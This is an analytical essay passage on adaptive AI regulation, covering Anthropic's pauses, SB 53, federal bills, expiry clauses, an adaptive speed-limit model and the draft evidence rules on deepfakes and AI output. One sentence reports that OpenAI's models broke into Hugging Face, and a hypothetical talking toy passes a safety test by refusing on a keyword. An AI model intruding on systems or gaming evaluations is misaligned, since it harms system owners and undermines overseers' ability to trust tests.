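Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days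 would total 12 to 18 months, which might be enough to finish some of the slower studies.

The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models for now (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), gaining about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times.

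Nine months after declaring that it couldn't promise to pause alone, Anthropic did pause alone, and investors didn't punish it, though the delay is short and one morning's share price proves little. No threshold triggered the delay, and Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. An April 2026 clarification to the policy states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It is equally free not to pause, so outsiders can't plan around a safeguard that depends on the company's judgment in a given month.

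### The charge of regulatory capture

The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving rules.

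The charge is plausible. In Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval, costly tests can favor established firms, and Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A company that has already adopted a practice also gains when the law requires competitors to adopt it.

But some of Amodei's proposals seem to work against Anthropic's interests. They would let the government block the company's internal training as well as its releases. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies use compliance with AI legislation as a shield against lawsuits. Liability affects the break-even calculation, since a company that must pay for more of the harm will demand stronger evidence before it goes ahead.

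A proposal that benefits its author can still be a good one. The strength of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends partly on where a law would set its thresholds. If testing duties began only at a high level of capability, they would fall on a few rich companies, and start-ups would have little to fear. Sacks would have a better case if the duties began at a much lower level, or if the large developers chose the testers.

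### California's law and the bills in Congress

California already turns some company promises into legal duties. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer that trains such models and has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If it doesn't follow its own framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

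The law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's February revision. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't necessarily violate the law.

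Senate Bill 53 handles definitions better. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the bill's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Lawfare warns that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a fixed technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. An annual review protects against that with little effort, although the legislature doesn't have to accept the recommendations.

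Three proposals in Congress go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies write their own frameworks and must follow them; the state can't block a model |
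| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Proposed | The least prescriptive of the three federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the federal bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have displaced state rules for three years. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan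 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version dropped that aim.

Leaving state laws in place keeps Congress from removing existing protection before its replacement works, which would be one kind of premature trust. The replacement could take a while because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026) in less than five months. A voluntary policy can keep up with the technology in a way a statute can't, but the company can loosen it just as fast.

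Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Meanwhile, the administration has been acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the government's current approach to releases. Until Congress passes a law, the administration can change that approach as easily as a company can change its policy.

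## Forms of rule that can change with the evidence

Lawmakers who want a rule to change with the evidence must decide, when they draft it, what will trigger a change and who will make it. Besides the forms already described, they can use an *expiry clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, or a *reserve rule*, a finished draft that officials hold back until they think they need it.

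| Form of rule | Works only if | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Courts can trace the harm afterwards and make someone pay | Nobody traces the harm, or it is too large or permanent to repay |
| Performance standard | Someone can measure the result that matters | A system passes the test and does badly in use |
| Conditional rule | Lawmakers can name the right event in advance | The event is ambiguous, or companies work around the measure |
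| Expiry clause | Lawmakers have good evidence by the date and look at it | They renew the rule without looking, or let a needed one lapse |
| Staged permission | Early stages resemble later ones | A rare harm appears only at full scale |
| Reserve rule | Warning signs appear in time to adopt the draft | The signs come late, or adoption takes years |

### The case for general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should write very few new rules for AI. He says that people have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation has usually been a mistake.

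One reason is that lawmakers can't forecast. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson argues that the knowledge they would need is scattered among many people and keeps changing, so they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Their mistakes are then hard to correct, because updating a regulation has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and rely on informal guidance, for which they are less accountable. Specific rules also tend to favor established companies, because a few large firms each have a lot at stake in the details while each member of the public has little, so the firms do most of the lobbying.

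Dickinson thinks society can risk this restraint because tort, contract and criminal law already cover most of what AI can do wrong. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that defames someone. Liability has always depended on whether a person or company was at fault for releasing a damaging falsehood, regardless of whether a human typed it. After a crash involving an autonomous machine, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether an operator was careless. If the victim can't show exactly what went wrong, an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* lets the court infer negligence from the kind of accident. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody predicted.

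The court filings support this argument, since Rule 11 already covered the invented police testimony that Florida's new certificate missed. But general law deals much less well with irreversible harm. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it count the full harm of a disaster that costs far more. Dickinson and Frazier respond to complaints about slow courts by arguing that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes. That is reasonable for losses that money can repair, but a court can't compensate people who died in an epidemic.

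Harm that nobody can trace is another difficulty. Suppose a lender's program wrongly rejects applicants, causing $10 million of harm, and the lender could fix it for $1 million. If only 5% of the harm ever leads to a successful claim, the lender expects to pay $500,000, so it saves money by not fixing the fault. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 20, but they would have to know how many victims never sued.

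General rules can also contain outdated assumptions about technology. England's presumption that computers work correctly applied to every computer, yet it left the Post Office defendants to find the flaw in Horizon. Dickinson and Frazier themselves point to the US Copyright Act of 1976, which courts have struggled to apply to AI even though it covers works in any medium "now known or later developed." A specific rule at least names the technology it was written for, which makes it easier to see when the rule is out of date.

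The two writers accept "targeted, temporary statutes" where AI creates new risks to whole systems, so their disagreement with people who want legislation is largely about how many such risks there are.

### Standards that measure results

A performance standard doesn't have to name a technology, but someone has to test for the result. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that tests of AI can't support such a standard. US regulators, by contrast, crash cars at 35 miles per hour. The forces are smaller at lower speeds, so a car that protects its occupants in the test should also protect them in many crashes that weren't tested.

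No comparable theory connects a chatbot's answers to one set of questions with its answers to another. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing any sentence with that word. It might then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

The argument is strong against tests done before release but weaker against results measured in use. A pollster can estimate how people will vote without a theory of why, provided the sample is random. Similarly, the IIHS researchers could compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers without knowing how the software makes its decisions. Their evidence remains useful as long as the software and the roads stay much the same. So a performance standard suits driving, where crashes are frequent enough to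 measure, much better than a danger that regulators must prevent from happening even once.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve what the AI does in high-risk uses. That remedy is doubtful, given evidence from medical imaging that a reviewer can introduce more errors than she removes.

### What happens on the expiry date

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer no statute, but recommend three devices to legislators who insist on one. An expiry clause means that a rule must "earn renewal with evidence". A sunrise clause delays a rule until a condition is met, such as an agency having the staff and tests to enforce it. The European Commission initially proposed a similar delay for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The third device is a mandatory review, for which the statute should specify in advance who will do it, what they will measure and which findings will lead to repeal.

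Choosing an expiry date requires a forecast of how fast the fault will shrink. In the AI scribe example, the fault halved every year and the check stopped being worthwhile after two years, so a two-year expiry clause would have been ideal. But if the fault halved only every two years, the check would still be preventing $40 of harm and costing $20 when the rule lapsed.

The clause also determines which error lawmakers risk by doing nothing. A permanent rule may become outdated, while one that expires may leave people trusting the technology too soon. With the original scribe figures, dropping the check was right only if the fault was at least 75% likely to be gone. By the same reasoning, automatic expiry is the better default only if lawmakers expect to be that confident by the date they choose.

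Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will properly review expiring laws, because elections reward visible action over patient study, but they give no figures on how often such reviews happen. The history of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, offers some evidence for both sides. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two, one of which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, Congress banned the bulk collection when it renewed the power, and in 2020 it let the power lapse. For years the expiry dates had given legislators a chance to reconsider the power, but most of the public didn't know enough about its use to demand that they do so.

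Texas gets more regular reviews because it funds a commission with its own staff to carry them out. Since 1977 the commission has examined most state agencies before their expiry dates, and the legislature has abolished or merged dozens of them. The usual interval is 12 years, which would be far too long for a rule about AI.

### Laws that adjust automatically

An expiry clause still requires lawmakers to act at the right time. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that they pass alternative rules now and let later events determine which ones apply. A *trigger* imposes a duty once a set point is reached, a *sliding scale* strengthens it gradually, and a *decision tree* specifies different rules for different outcomes. For instance, unemployment benefits would rise if AI destroyed jobs, and workers might get better sick leave if it created them.

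Skladany sees three benefits: the response is ready before the problem grows, lawmakers don't have to agree on which future is coming, and companies know in advance how their duties will change. Unlike the AI developers' if–then commitments, such a law would bind every company, carry penalties and let the public decide how much safety is enough.

The unemployment trigger is a good design because governments already publish the necessary figures, and people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause. Skladany's proposal to restrict children's access to AI if it harms their education is harder to automate. Test scores might fall for many reasons, and someone would have to show that AI was responsible before the restriction took effect.

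Skladany also suggests banning certain training data, such as research on how to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, once models reach a chosen benchmark. A company could avoid the ban by deliberately scoring badly on that benchmark. Even if every company were honest, the benchmark could become a poor guide to danger, as the EU's computing threshold did. Skladany answers that legislators can always amend an adaptive law. But the more they expect to amend it, the less it gives companies the stability he promises.

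### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo ask which rule works best when the regulator knows little about the company it regulates. In their model, a technology is either good or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. People can learn *by doing*, because wider use reveals the effects, or *by waiting*, because some side effects and study results take time to appear. Expanding use is risky because it can't be reversed, while waiting delays any benefits.

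The company shares society's interest in a good technology but is too eager, because it either bears only part of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else the company has learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, given the public evidence, and makes that the maximum. The company can go more slowly without penalty. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates how much further expansion to allow.

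An invented example with two one-year periods shows how the limit works. A technology has a 60% chance of being good. Each unit in use adds 1 a year to society's welfare if the technology is good and subtracts 2 if it is harmful. The company can run 0, 10 or 100 units and can never scale back. Running 10 units for a year reveals whether the technology is good or harmful, but nothing is learned in a year without any units.

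| Rule | Two-year total if good | Two-year total if harmful | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No limit, 100 units from the start | +200 | −400 | −40 |
| Permanent limit of 10 | +20 | −40 | −4 |
| Limit of 10, rising to 100 if the results are good | +110 | −40 | +50 |

Suppose the company gets all the benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm. Starting with 100 units is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 to the company, and starting with 10 is worth 0.6 × 110 − 0.4 × 10 = 62. Without a limit, the company would start with 100, even though that choice has an expected loss for society. The permanent limit does slightly worse than a ban, because society bears the risk of the experiment but the limit stays the same whatever the result.

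The right limit also depends on how people learn. If a one-year laboratory study could settle the question without anyone using the technology, the regulator should set the limit at zero for the first year and allow 100 units only after a good result. This approach would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, compared with 50 for learning by use.

The first theorem in *Technology Speed Limits* shows that the adaptive limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however much it undervalues harm. No tax or fixed cap can guarantee more. In the example, the worst case is a company that knows nothing beyond the public evidence. Society then gets 50, which is what the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself and the most any rule could achieve with the same information. If the company privately knows that the technology is harmful, it stays at zero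 because it bears some of the harm. The expected value to society rises to 0.6 × 110 = 66. A company that undervalues harm holds back only when the danger is great enough to worry even it, so its restraint helps society.

The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, as it does here, the adaptive limit is the only rule that offers this guarantee and is also *time-consistent*. This means that the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in at least one. A regulator can therefore be expected to keep to the limit without binding itself in advance. Anthropic's original promise to pause was weak because it needed that kind of binding.

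Several of the model's assumptions matter a lot in practice. It includes only one company, while AI developers race one another. It also assumes that a slow company is being cautious, but a company might hold back a useful product to protect sales of an older one. Finally, it assumes that the regulator can see how widely the technology is used and stop the company when use reaches the limit.

A moving limit also needs good evidence, and even the "best guarantee" can be a poor one if the regulator learns little from the early stages. If a year with 10 units exposes a harmful technology only half the time, and the technology looks good the other half, the expected value of the moving limit falls from 50 to 14. Utah's stages for prescription renewals are much like this limit, but the first covers only 250 patients, too few to reveal a rare fatal error.

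Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a harmful technology that someone might fix while it is in use. Their results still hold if faults are no easier to fix once the technology has spread widely. Waiting then has a second benefit, because it gives engineers time to fix the technology as well as observe it. A regulator who expects a fault to be fixed should account for that chance when setting the limit, but has no reason to remove the limit before the fault is fixed.

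The right limit can also change quickly. In June 2026 the two economists wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The next month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The deepfake rule held in reserve

US rulemakers have been more cautious about changing evidence law. An advisory committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years studying whether the Federal Rules of Evidence, which determine what a federal court may hear, need new provisions on AI. One of its concerns is deepfakes, realistic images and recordings fabricated with AI.

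Under Rule 901, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a draft Rule 901(c) with a stricter procedure. Anyone who calls an item a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that it is one. If they did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. A litigant therefore couldn't force an inquiry into every video just by pointing out that deepfakes exist.

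In May 2026 the committee decided that the rule wasn't yet warranted, because courts had seen few deepfake challenges. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). The committee would rather perfect the draft and hold it "in abeyance" so that it can act without delay if the problem grows. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, called this having "something in the bullpen" (quoted by PYMNTS).

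Writing the draft early saves less time than it might seem. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes the text as "prepared, but not approved", and it would still need public comment and several further approvals. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that the legal scholar Rebecca Delfino estimated judges would lack new tools for at least three to five years. A reserve rule would be much more useful if it had already been through those steps and only a stated event were needed to bring it into force.

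The survey is also a poor warning system. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes an argument that the evidence rules depend on the unstated premise that people can tell real media from synthetic well enough for the process to work. No one will challenge a deepfake that fools everyone, so the count could stay low because the fakes had improved. It could also rise because litigants had begun to call genuine recordings fake. A regular blind test of whether judges can pick out fakes made with current tools would measure the danger more directly.

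Canada has tried two other approaches. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the Council's new guidance shows judges how to apply existing evidence law to suspected deepfakes but creates no new law. Ontario is writing formal rules instead, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province expected to have the text in November.

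### Proposed Rule 707

The committee is also concerned about evidence that a party openly presents as AI output. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any AI they rely on. But a technician who ran a facial recognition program might report its match without knowing how the program works. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing general law can handle most AI evidence, but he finds a gap here. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

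Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output to the same standard as expert testimony. The judiciary opened it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

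Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to bring an expert. Some warned that this requirement would become outdated if AI could one day validate itself. The committee's redraft handles that possibility well. It normally requires an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The rule would stop applying altogether to a process so well established that courts accept its reliability without proof. Individual AI tools could therefore become exempt from the requirement as they prove reliable, and nobody would have to predict when that will happen or rewrite the rule when it does.

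Even so, the redraft has not advanced. The committee decided in May 2026 not to seek another round of comments yet, and in June its parent body sent both the rule and the deepfake draft back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether either rule was necessary (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). The committee doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

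Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But courts have long had to decide when to admit the words of people who can't be cross-examined, including the dead. Changing one definition in a general rule might also be easier than agreeing on a new rule that has to define AI.

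### Who holds the evidence

All these forms depend on someone measuring how well the technology works, and often the company selling it does the measuring. For example, Doctronic's own doctors judge its renewals, and Waymo writes the accounts of its own crashes. Making companies submit more documents helps only if the regulator has people who can evaluate them. Dickinson and Frazier compare unread AI audits with US environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each even though the government has little information about their benefits.

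Someone must also have the power to act on the results. One Utah official can amend the terms of the prescription trial in writing, while a change to the federal evidence rules takes years. An official who can change a rule quickly can correct mistakes, but can also remove a safeguard under pressure. A rule can, for instance, let an official tighten a limit at once but require published evidence and a waiting period before anyone loosens it.

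Whoever benefits from the present rule has little reason to gather evidence quickly. A company that may continue until someone proves its product dangerous benefits from continued uncertainty. A company that needs good results before it can expand will try to produce them quickly, though it may also be tempted to exaggerate them.

Governments can have the same interest. The Justice Department, which called Rule 707 a response to speculative needs, employs the prosecutors who would have to find experts under the rule. The department may be right that the problem is rare, but outsiders would need a record of how often prosecutors present AI output without an expert to check that.
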